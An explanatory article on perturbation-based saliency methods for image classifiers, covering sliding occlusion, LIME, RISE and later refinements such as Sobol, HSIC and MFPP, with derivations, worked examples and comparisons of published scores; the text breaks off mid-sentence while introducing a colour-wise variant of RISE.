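# Perturbation-based saliency maps after simple occlusion: random masks, learned masks, smoothing and generative fills

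## What does a perturbation-based saliency map measure, and why does covering a region mislead?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability, called a score, for each of its classes. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks trained on ImageNet, whose 2012 training set has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A saliency map gives each pixel a number for how much it matters to one class's score, and is usually shown as a heat map over the photograph.

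People want these maps because a classifier's high accuracy doesn't show what evidence it uses. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which only the polar bears stand in snow. A classifier could label every bear correctly by detecting the snow and ignoring the animal. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a real case in which ResNet50, a widely used network, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The saliency map for the "cow" score highlighted the black sheep.

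A perturbation-based saliency map is made by altering part of the picture, running the classifier again and comparing the scores. The simplest versions need only the classifier's input and output, whereas gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in each pixel, need access to the network's internals. But a perturbation-based map measures the effect of only one kind of alteration, so two maps of the same prediction can disagree simply because the picture was altered differently for each.

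### Masks, fills and maps

Ideally the alteration would take a region away and leave everything else alone. But a classifier has no input that means "nothing here". Most models need all of their inputs to make any prediction, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out, so something has to go into the hole. Nearly every method in this family builds its altered image in the same way:

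$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot f$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $m$ is the mask (a grid of values between 0 and 1), $f$ is the fill, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel, 0 replaces it with the fill, and 0.3 gives a blend of 30% original and 70% fill. The convention varies between papers. Dabkowski and Gal write the formula as above, while Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, use 1 for a removed pixel.

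Covert and colleagues showed that 26 explanation methods, many of them for data other than images, differ in only three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Saliency methods rarely differ in the second choice, since most measure the probability of a single class. The third involves two decisions in practice, because a method needs masks to try before it has scores to summarise. The three questions to ask of any saliency method are therefore which masks it uses, what it fills the covered region with, and how it turns the scores into a map.

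Each choice can be made independently of the others. RISE, for example, averages over random masks but uses the same fill as the oldest method in the family and measures the same probability.

### Sliding occlusion and LIME

That oldest method is sliding occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network was locating the object in a picture or just using the surroundings. The procedure is short:

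1. Run the classifier on the untouched image and note the class score $s(x)$.
2. Put a grey square over the top left corner and run it again.
3. Move the square by a fixed step (the stride), left to right and top to bottom, running the classifier at every stop.
4. At each position $i$, record the drop $A_i = s(x) - s(\tilde{x}_i)$. The grid of drops, stretched to the size of the image, is the map.

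Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself, so low values mark the regions that matter most to the prediction. In the first of their three photographs, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the grey square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view. In the second, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on a car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. They concluded that the network localises objects. Three hand-picked pictures are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the tennis ball example shows that covering the right region can be very informative.

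*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an occlusion method by Zhou and colleagues that fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, gives up the square. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cut the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They then grey out a random set of superpixels, run the classifier, and repeat this many times. Each altered image $\tilde{x}_i$ has a list $z_i$ of ones and zeros that marks which superpixels are present. The last step fits a linear model to the results by choosing weights $w$ that minimise

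$$\sum_i \pi_i \left( s(\tilde{x}_i) - w \cdot z_i \right)^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(-D(x, \tilde{x}_i)^2 / \sigma^2\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the original and the altered image and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weighting falls off. Images close to the original therefore count for more. A cap on the number of non-zero weights (ten, in the authors' example with Google's Inception network) keeps the explanation short. Each superpixel's weight becomes the saliency of all its pixels.

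"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that a list of present and absent superpixels cannot explain some predictions. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no particular superpixel is responsible, because the tone covers the whole image.

### Four faults

Sliding occlusion removes one region at a time, so it misses parts that can substitute for each other. For example, suppose a cat detector returns 0.9 if at least one ear is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering either ear alone leaves the score at 0.9, because the other ear is enough. Both ears therefore get a drop of zero, the same as the background, although covering both would lower the score by 0.8. Covert and colleagues describe this as a general shortcoming of removing features individually, since correlated features can all score near zero even when they are important as a group.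 LIME handles this case better because some of its random samples hide both ears. A linear fit to all four combinations of visible and hidden ears, weighted equally, gives each ear 0.4.

The size and shape of the covered region are also arbitrary. A small grey square may hide too little to move the score, and a big one spreads importance over whatever lies near the object. Agarwal and Nguyen cite earlier work finding that the choice can change the map radically. They also ran sliding occlusion on 1,000 images with five patch sizes, from 5×5 to 53×53 pixels, and compared each image's maps in pairs. The maps were not consistent. However, only identical maps would have scored a perfect 1 on the similarity measures they used, so that finding alone does not show how much the maps differed.

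Superpixels are still arbitrary shapes, because they follow colour and texture, not what the patches depict. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which came out of work on medical images, reports that the division goes wrong when something partly covers the object or when the image is noisy. Noise can make the superpixels very unequal in size, and that alone changes the areas that LIME marks as relevant. The paper proposes letting a person draw the regions by hand. Researchers are still working on the problem ten years after LIME appeared. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of segmenting scanned or photographed documents for the same three-step procedure.

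Probably the most serious of the four faults is that the altered picture is unlike the images the classifier learned from. A photograph with a flat grey square in it is an out-of-distribution input, and the classifier's output on such an input is a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Agarwal and Nguyen illustrate this with a photograph of a freight car, for which ResNet50 gives the correct label a probability of 0.832. The probability falls to 0.391 when a grey patch covers part of the car, and to 0.003 when LIME's superpixels grey out the background and leave the car in view. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the background matters far more to the label "freight car" than the freight car does.

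Some of that second drop may be legitimate, since a freight car's surroundings can be real evidence for one, and this is a single picture. Stronger evidence comes from a larger test by the same authors, who ran LIME on 200 images with 500 altered versions of each and recorded the network's top prediction for all 100,000 pictures. About 20.5% of the predictions fell into three classes, jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). An even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would put 0.3% there. The grey patchwork evidently supplies evidence of its own, whatever the photograph underneath shows.

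The drop in the score therefore reflects both the loss of the evidence in the covered region and the effect of the strange content that replaces it, and the size of the drop doesn't show how much each contributes. In LIME, the second effect can be much larger than the first. Agarwal and Nguyen found that its grey images often score close to zero whichever superpixels are missing. The linear fit then has almost no variation to explain, and the resulting map can look random and change with the random seed. Fills other than grey can also distort the score. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a plain green patch might pass for grass and so raise the score of any animal that often appears on grass, such as a giraffe.

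Finally, these methods need many runs of the classifier. Sliding occlusion needs one for every position of the patch, and Fleuret notes in *Visualizing the processing in the input* that there would ideally be as many positions as pixels. For the usual 224×224 input, that is 50,176 runs per image. Agarwal and Nguyen called this prohibitively slow and settled for a 29×29 patch with a stride of 3, which gives a 66×66 map and requires 4,356 runs. LIME's default in their tests was 1,000 altered images. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one Inception prediction took around ten minutes. Hardware has improved since then, but the methods still need many runs.

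Fixing either the first fault or the last makes the other worse. Covert and colleagues count one run per region for removing regions singly, but $2^d$ runs to account exactly for every combination of $d$ regions. With LIME's default of 50 superpixels, that is about $10^{15}$ runs. Any method for detecting cases like the two ears therefore has to sample the combinations or search them efficiently.

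### Five scores for comparing maps

Researchers who claim to have fixed these faults rely largely on a few scores. As Agarwal and Nguyen note, no established dataset provides correct saliency maps to compare against, so all of the scores are proxies. Three test the map on the classifier itself, and two compare it with boxes people drew around the objects.

The **deletion score** comes from Petsiuk and colleagues. Rank the pixels by saliency, set the top batch to zero, run the classifier, and carry on until the whole image is blank. Then plot the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under that curve:

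$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p(t)\, dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability once the most salient fraction $t$ has gone. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability collapses early and the area is small, so low is good. Agarwal and Nguyen removed 1,792 pixels at a time, which makes 28 steps for a 224×224 image.

The **insertion score** reverses the deletion process. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in order of saliency, and again takes the area under the probability curve. A higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred start because restoring pixels on a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval region on flat grey as a balloon. They kept the constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often compensate for small blurred patches by using their surroundings.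 In their tests with ResNet50 on ImageNet, sliding occlusion with a 64×64 patch scored 0.142 on deletion and 0.662 on insertion.

In the **pointing game**, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, only the single most salient point counts. If it falls inside the box that a person drew around the object, that is a hit:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The published figure is the average over all object categories in the dataset.

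**Localisation error** asks for the object's whole extent. Cut the map off at some threshold, draw the tightest box around what remains, and compare that box with the human one by their intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area shared by the two boxes}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

An IoU above 0.5 counts as a success, and the error is the share of images that fail. Dabkowski and Gal fix the saliency map's threshold at 0.5, while Agarwal and Nguyen try values from 0 to 0.95 of the map's maximum, in steps of 0.05, and keep the one with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out images. Error rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

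Dabkowski and Gal's **saliency metric** also starts from a box but gives it back to the classifier. Take the tightest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, crop the image to it, and enlarge the crop to the classifier's input size, ignoring the aspect ratio. If $a$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the class probability for the enlarged crop, the metric is

$$s(a, p) = \log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log(p)$$

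A lower score is better, and the ideal is a small crop that the classifier still recognises with confidence. With natural logarithms, a crop of 20% of the image that keeps a probability of 0.9 scores about −1.50. Keeping the entire image at the same probability scores 0.11, and a 20% crop with a probability of only 0.1 scores 0.69. The floor of 0.05 keeps the metric stable for very small crops, so a crop of 1% of the image scores no better than one of 5% at the same probability. The metric uses a crop instead of a masked image so that a mask can't score well because its pattern disturbs the network.

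## How does RISE build a map from random masks?

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) handles the cat's two ears by hiding many parts of the image at once, in thousands of random combinations. Unlike LIME, it doesn't use superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues run the classifier on every altered image and give each pixel the average score of the images in which it was visible. The score tends to be higher when an important pixel is visible, so that pixel's average should be high too.

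### From an average to a sum of masks

Let $M$ be a random mask and $M(\lambda)$ its value at pixel $\lambda$. RISE fills removed pixels with zeros, so the altered image is simply $x \odot M$ and its score is $s(x \odot M)$. Suppose for now that every mask value is either 0 or 1. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is then the expected score given that the pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, s(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \,\right]$$

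To turn this into something easy to compute, write the expectation as a sum over every possible mask $m$ and apply the definition of conditional probability:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]} \sum_m s(x \odot m)\, P[M = m,\ M(\lambda) = 1]$$

The joint probability in the sum equals $P[M=m]$ if the mask $m$ keeps the pixel, and 0 if it doesn't. Both cases fit in the single expression $m(\lambda)\,P[M=m]$. And because $M(\lambda)$ is always 0 or 1, the probability that it equals 1 is the same as its mean, $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$. Therefore

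$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_m s(x \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M=m]$$

The whole map is thus a weighted sum of masks, divided by the mean mask. Each mask's weight is the score it produces times the probability of drawing it. The sum has far too many terms to evaluate, so RISE draws $N$ masks at random and takes an average, which is a Monte Carlo estimate:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

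A program only has to keep a running total the size of the image, add each mask multiplied by its score, and divide at the end. It can do this for all classes at once, since each run of the classifier returns a score for every class. Facebook's public implementation, *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, works this way. It divides by $N$ but not by the mean mask. When half of the mask is visible on average, this halves every value but doesn't change the ranking of the pixels.

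A user can then compare maps for different classes on the same picture. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, ResNet50 scores a photograph of two birds 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". The "person" map shows that most of the evidence for that class comes from the bird on the left.

### An example with three cells

An invented image has only three cells, A, B and C. The classifier returns 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise, so C has no effect. The eight possible masks are equally likely.

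Hiding one cell at a time doesn't distinguish the cells, because the score stays at 0.9 as long as A or B is visible. RISE gives A and B higher values than C. All four masks that show A score 0.9, as do all four that show B, so both cells have a value of 0.9. Of the four masks that show C, three also show A or B and score 0.9, while the fourth shows C alone and scores 0.1. C's value is therefore $(3 \times 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7$.

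| Cell | Drop when hidden alone | Mean score when visible (the RISE value) | Mean score when hidden | Visible minus hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

C gets 0.7 although it is irrelevant, because 0.7 is the mean score over all eight masks. Only differences within a RISE map are meaningful, so a value of 0.7 might mark the background in one picture and the most important region in another. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) reports that the range of RISE values varies greatly from image to image, and proposes subtracting a baseline map so that irrelevant pixels are near zero.

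The last column of the table is known in game theory as the Banzhaf value, which measures how much a player adds to a randomly chosen coalition. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE computes only the mean over the masks that include a feature, and doesn't subtract the mean over those that leave it out. With a keep probability of 0.5, this doesn't change the ranking. The overall mean lies halfway between these two means, so each cell's RISE value exceeds the overall mean by exactly half its Banzhaf value (0.2 for A, 0 for C).

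LIME's linear fit also produces Banzhaf values if all samples count equally and nothing limits the number of non-zero weights, which is why each of the cat's ears got 0.4. So in principle RISE is no better than LIME at finding evidence that has a substitute. If RISE's maps are better, the reason has to be the shape or number of its masks.

The example also shows why RISE needs many masks. The gap between A and C is 0.2. With 100 random masks, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.11, so C could come out above A by chance. With 8,000 masks, the standard error is about 0.012. As with any Monte Carlo estimate, the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many masks.

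### How RISE draws its masks

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to draw a mask by flipping a coin for each pixel. First, independent pixel masks can act like adversarial noise, where slight changes in pixel values may swing the classifier's score for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. Second, a 224×224 image has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible pixel masks, and a larger space of masks needs more samples for a good estimate.

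The second reason needs explaining, because the error of a Monte Carlo average depends on how much the scores vary, not directly on how many masks exist. Masking one pixel out of 50,176 hardly changes the score, so its effect would be lost in the noise. Masking a block of a thousand pixels changes the score much more.

RISE therefore draws coarse masks and enlarges them:

1. Make a 7×7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise to 0.
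2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells. Each cell now measures 32×32 pixels, and the result is one cell wider and taller than the image.
3. Cut out a 224×224 window at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction.

A 7×7 grid has $2^{49}$ patterns, about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$, and the random offset varies where the cell boundaries fall. The interpolation avoids the sharp edges that a grey square would add to the image, but the fill is still a constant colour. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that multiplying an already preprocessed image by the mask replaces the removed content with the colour that preprocessing maps to zero. For most ImageNet networks that is a mid-grey, because their preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training photographs.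 A RISE image loses about half its content to this grey, so it's still an out-of-distribution input.

Interpolation also gives the masks values between 0 and 1, although the derivation assumed only 0s and 1s. Covert and colleagues state that the "mean score when visible" reading holds only if one ignores this step. RISE actually computes a weighted average, in which a mask that leaves a pixel at 30% of its strength counts 30% as much for that pixel as one that leaves it untouched.

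Because the map is a sum of smooth masks, it is also smooth and can't show much detail smaller than a cell. A bird's eye ten pixels across will appear as a blob several times as wide. A finer grid can show more detail but needs more masks. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) found that grids with fewer than about six cells a side converge quickly to accurate but coarse maps. Grids with more than twelve cells a side gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. Small cells also make it less likely that a single mask leaves a whole feature visible, especially when the keep probability is low.

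Results on photographs of manufactured parts are consistent with this. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tried three grid sizes on MVTec AD, a dataset for finding defects, where RISE had done badly with an 8×8 grid. Finer grids didn't consistently improve the deletion score. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the score worsened from 0.656 with 8×8 cells to 0.989 with 16×16 and 0.914 with 32×32. For a ResNet18 variant, the scores were 0.886, 0.893 and 0.839 in the same order. The coarse grid alone therefore doesn't explain the poor results. But the comparison used 200 images for the 8×8 grid and only 50 for the others, and it didn't test whether more masks would have helped, as the 2022 findings suggest they would.

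### The original results

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on two standard networks, using 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by trial. They explained each network's top class for the ImageNet validation images and computed deletion and insertion scores. They compared RISE with sliding occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that combines the network's internal feature maps, weighted by how strongly each affects the class score.

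| Method | ResNet50 deletion (low is good) | ResNet50 insertion (high is good) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE comes first in all four columns, with its clearest lead on insertion. On deletion with VGG16, it is close to a tie with LIME, because RISE leads by only 0.0034 and its standard deviation over three runs was 0.0025. With ResNet50, the standard deviations were much smaller, at 0.0005 for deletion and 0.0006 for insertion. However, these figures describe averages over the whole dataset, which can be stable even if individual maps are noisy.

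The deletion score also fills removed pixels with a constant, much as the three perturbation methods do, which might favor them over Grad-CAM. That can't be the whole explanation, because the insertion score, which starts from a blurred image, ranks the four methods in the same order.

A more serious problem is that the methods used very different numbers of model runs. LIME used its default of 1,000 samples, while RISE used 8,000 for ResNet50. Sliding occlusion used a 64×64 square with a stride of 8, which allows only 441 positions inside the image. The table shows that RISE as published beats the other methods as people commonly ran them, but not how much of the gain comes from better masks and how much from eight or eighteen times as many runs.

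For the pointing game, Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with methods that use the network's internals, taking those methods' accuracies from earlier work on the same networks. On the VOC07 test set, RISE scored 87.33% with VGG16, well above the 80.00% of the next best method, c-MWP, which traces the class score back through the network's layers. With ResNet50 it scored 88.94%, slightly below c-MWP at 89.20% and CAM at 90.60%. CAM is the forerunner of Grad-CAM and works only with networks that have a particular layer just before the output. Accuracies were much lower on MSCOCO, another collection of labelled photographs, but RISE again came first with VGG16 (50.71% against 49.60%) and third with ResNet50 (55.58%, behind CAM's 58.4% and c-MWP's 57.4%).

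These are good results for a method that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. They are weaker evidence of whether the maps are faithful, as Petsiuk and colleagues stress. If a network recognises a car partly by the road under it, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower as a result.

Because RISE needs only a model's inputs and outputs, it can also explain models other than classifiers. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a captioning model by replacing the class score with the probability of the next word, given the image and the words so far. For a street scene captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made separate maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white", although "white" wasn't in the caption. The demonstration was small and included no measurements.

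### Noise and objects of varying size

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE needs a lot of computation and that its maps are sometimes noisy, particularly when objects vary in size. The failure cases they show include maps that pick out the more important features but also have blotches across the background. They attribute this partly to the sampling, since even 8,000 masks are a tiny subset of the possible ones, and leave smarter sampling to future work.

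They don't explain why size matters, but the three-cell example suggests a reason. If the object instead covers ten cells, any one of which is enough for a score of 0.9, each of those cells gets a RISE value of 0.9. A background cell gets 0.8992, because only one mask in 1,024 hides the whole object. The gap of 0.0008 is too small to detect with 8,000 masks, which give a standard error of about 0.014. Real classifiers lose confidence more gradually than this, but RISE should still work well when an object has two or three parts that can replace each other and badly when it has many. Small objects have the opposite problem, because they share a cell with the background around them.

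Nearly all of the noise in that example comes from uneven coverage. The formula divides by the expected value of the mask, which is 0.5 everywhere, but in any finite sample some pixels are visible slightly more often than others. When almost every mask produces a similar score, the weighted sum is roughly proportional to the average of the masks, so the map shows which pixels happened to be visible most often.

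This happens with real images too. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compared RISE maps with the plain average of the masks and called it "degradation" when the correlation between the two exceeded 0.8. In those cases RISE returned almost the same map whatever the image was. Such a map can have bright and dark regions like any other heat map, so a user who sees only one can't tell that it contains almost no information about the image.

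## How have later methods improved the random masks?

Some of the noise in a RISE map comes from how RISE averages its scores, and correcting it takes no extra runs of the classifier. The calculation below shows how much the correction matters in the invented three-cell example. It does not come from a published paper.

With a keep probability of 0.5, RISE estimates C's value by averaging $2\,s\,M(C)$ over the masks, where $s$ is a mask's score and $M(C)$ is 1 if the mask shows C. Three quarters of the masks score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, so the mean squared score is $0.75 \times 0.81 + 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.61$. Half of the masks show C, whatever they score, and the variance of the averaged quantity is

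$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.61 - 0.7^2 = 0.73$$

The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{0.73}/\sqrt{N} \approx 0.85/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 masks that is 0.085, against a true gap of 0.2 between A and C.

RISE divides by the expected number of masks that show C, which is $N/2$. If 56 masks out of 100 happen to show it, C's value comes out about 12% too high for that reason alone. Dividing by the actual number removes this error and leaves only the variation among the scores themselves, which have a variance of $0.61 - 0.49 = 0.12$:

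$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12}{N/2}} \approx \frac{0.49}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 masks that is 0.049. A's estimate has no error left, because every mask that shows A scores 0.9. The standard error of the gap between A and C therefore falls from 0.11 to 0.049, and RISE's own formula would need about five times as many masks to match that. Real RISE masks also have values between 0 and 1, so in practice the divisor would be the sum of the mask values at each pixel.

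The baseline correction in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* only shifts and stretches the RISE map, including its noise, so it doesn't have this effect.

A better divisor is also not enough for every image. For the object made of ten interchangeable cells, it cuts the standard error with 8,000 masks from 0.014 to about 0.0004, but the true gap is only 0.0008. Lowering the keep probability from 0.5 to 0.1 helps far more, because about 35% of the masks then hide the whole object and the gap grows to 0.28.

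*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* found a real case of this. For a photograph of several goldfish, three independent runs of RISE with 32,768 masks each gave different maps at a keep probability of 0.5. At 0.1 the maps agreed, but only near the end of the runs. The paper suggests that the maps differed at 0.5 because at least one goldfish almost always shows when half the picture is visible. At the usual setting, only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs had maps that agreed after 32,768 masks, four times the number RISE normally uses. That count depends on the paper's cut-off for agreement, which was the most common distance between maps. A user also can't tell in advance which keep probability a photograph needs, and a low one rarely leaves a large feature whole.

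### Getting more out of each run

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, deal with the noise by comparing masks that differ in only one cell. They borrow the total Sobol index from engineering, where it measures how much of the variation in a model's output involves a given input, either alone or in combination with others. For a grid of $d$ cells the procedure is:

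1. Draw $N$ masks $A_1, \dots, A_N$ and another $N$ masks $B_1, \dots, B_N$, with values anywhere between 0 and 1. A quasi-random sequence spreads them more evenly than independent draws would.
2. For each cell $i$, copy every mask $A_j$ but take cell $i$ from $B_j$. Call the copy $C_j^{(i)}$.
3. Run the classifier on all the masked images and compute

$$\hat{S}_{T_i} = \frac{1}{\hat{V}} \cdot \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( s(A_j) - s(C_j^{(i)}) \right)^2$$

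where $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the scores $s(A_j)$. In the three-cell image, changing C never changes the score, so C's index is exactly 0 however few masks there are. With on/off masks, A and B would each get $0.08/0.12 \approx 0.67$. They add up to more than 1 because the index credits their joint effect to both.

The method needs $N(d+2)$ runs. Fel and colleagues used $N = 32$ and an 11×11 grid ($d = 121$), which required 3,936 runs, compared with 8,000 for RISE. On 2,000 ImageNet images, their deletion scores were slightly better than RISE's for all four networks tested, for example 0.121 compared with 0.127 for ResNet50V2. Cutting the number of runs to 492 worsened that score to 0.151.

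They also checked how quickly each method converges by correlating its pixel ranking after fewer runs with its ranking after 10,000 runs. At 7,000 runs, the correlation was 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE. This measures repeatability rather than accuracy, since a method can converge quickly to a misleading map.

Because the index squares the differences, it can't distinguish a region that supports the class from one that counts against it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed version, which takes each cell's sign from the effect of covering that cell alone. It raised pointing-game accuracy on VOC07 from 87.7% to 89.8% with VGG16, but lowered it from 89.6% to 86.7% with ResNet50. The sign is also unreliable when covering one region alone changes nothing, as with the cat's two ears.

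Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reduce the number of runs further. Sobol sampling needs a separate batch of masks for each cell, whereas their method, like RISE, uses every mask for every cell. It measures the statistical dependence between a cell's state and the score with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

$$\text{HSIC}_i = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\, \mathrm{tr}(K_i H L H)$$

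$K_i$ is a table that shows, for each pair of masks, whether the two treat cell $i$ the same way. $L$ is a matching table of how similar their scores are, $H$ subtracts the averages, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal. The result is large if masks that treat cell $i$ the same way also tend to produce similar scores. For a cell that is either on or off, this amounts to comparing the whole distribution of scores when the cell is visible with the distribution when it is hidden. RISE uses only the mean score when the cell is visible. Subtracting the averages also removes the coverage error that RISE's published formula leaves in.

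Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1,536 masks on a 7×7 grid. They compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and timed them on ResNet50:

| Method | ResNet50 deletion (low is good) | ResNet50 insertion (high is good) | EfficientNet deletion | EfficientNet insertion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.113 | 0.439 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.104 | 0.309 | 5.3 |
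| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.095 | 0.357 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.094 | 0.366 | 1.7 |

HSIC is more than eight times as fast as RISE with 764 masks and has better deletion scores. RISE has much better insertion scores on all four networks tested. Novello and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the maps, since sharp peaks score well on deletion, while RISE's more diffuse maps score well on insertion because they restore useful secondary detail early. If so, the two scores partly measure how spread out a map is, and neither shows which method is more faithful.

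The table also weakens the case for Sobol. RISE beats it on deletion with ResNet50, and did so with VGG16 too, whereas Fel and colleagues had found the opposite. Sobol's deletion scores for all four networks match to three decimal places in the two papers, so the reversal comes entirely from RISE's better scores in the second paper.

HSIC can also show which regions act together. The interaction between two cells is their joint value minus their separate values. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers was 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. A heat map cannot display such a pair. However, Novello and colleagues chose their example images by hand, and they note that many images have no significant interactions.

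Letting early results guide the later masks can also save runs. Vasu and Long (2020), in *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations*, refine the map over several rounds and adapt the sampling each time. Unlike RISE, their method also uses a matrix of affinities computed from a deep network's features.

### Masks that follow the picture

RISE's square cells don't follow the outlines of objects, so a cell often covers part of an object and part of its background. *MFPP* (Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid; Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the grid with image segments. The pyramid is five segmentations of the same picture, into 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 pieces. Each mask blacks out a random selection of pieces from one segmentation, and the map is the usual weighted sum of masks. Large pieces can hide a whole object and small ones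 can isolate a detail, which addresses RISE's trouble with objects of varying size. Because MFPP uses several segmentations, its map also depends less on any one of them than LIME's does.

Yang and colleagues tested the maps with the pointing game. Their main results use 20,000 masks, but they also report a version with 4,000. RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
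|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 86.4% | 86.6% | 51.1% | 54.4% |
| MFPP, 4,000 masks | 86.1% | 88.7% | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| MFPP, 20,000 masks | 87.0% | 89.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% |

The fairest comparison is on VGG16, where both methods use 4,000 masks and RISE is slightly ahead. On ResNet50, MFPP does better on VOC07 and about equally well on COCO with half as many masks. Segments may therefore save some model runs on some networks, but much of the headline improvement comes from using more masks. The pointing game checks only the highest point in each map, so it doesn't test the more detailed outlines visible in the example maps.

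*MorphoSHAP* (2026) also works with shapes at several scales, but attributes the prediction to the shapes themselves. Each contribution has a geometric type and a size, so the method can describe in words what kind of structure supported a prediction. It can also project the contributions onto the image as an ordinary heat map.

### The colour behind the mask

All of these changes concern the masks, and a map also depends on the fill. RISE's hidden fill is the average colour $\mu$, because RISE applies the mask after preprocessing has subtracted that colour:

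$$m \odot (x - \mu) = \big( m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \mu \big) - \mu$$

The right-hand side is what preprocessing would produce from an image with $\mu$ painted into the holes.

To test whether the choice of fill matters, *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* reran RISE on ResNet50 with black, mid-grey, white, the average colour and a heavily blurred copy of the image as fills. Each map used 16,384 masks, and the comparison excluded images whose maps still varied between runs, so sampling noise can't easily explain the differences. In one photograph, the number of people the map highlighted changed with the fill. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one fill and its feet with a different fill.

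The paper concludes that perturbation methods are too unreliable for practical use, but its evidence on fills is too limited to support that. It shows four example images and doesn't report how often the map changes or by how much. The examples do show that a RISE map can depend on a fill colour the user didn't choose.

MC-RISE, the colour-wise method, makes use of this dependence. A plain RISE map can't show whether a region of a traffic sign matters for its shape or its colour, because a grey cell removes both. MC-RISE fills each hidden cell with red, green, blue, white or black at random and makes a separate map for each colour $k$:

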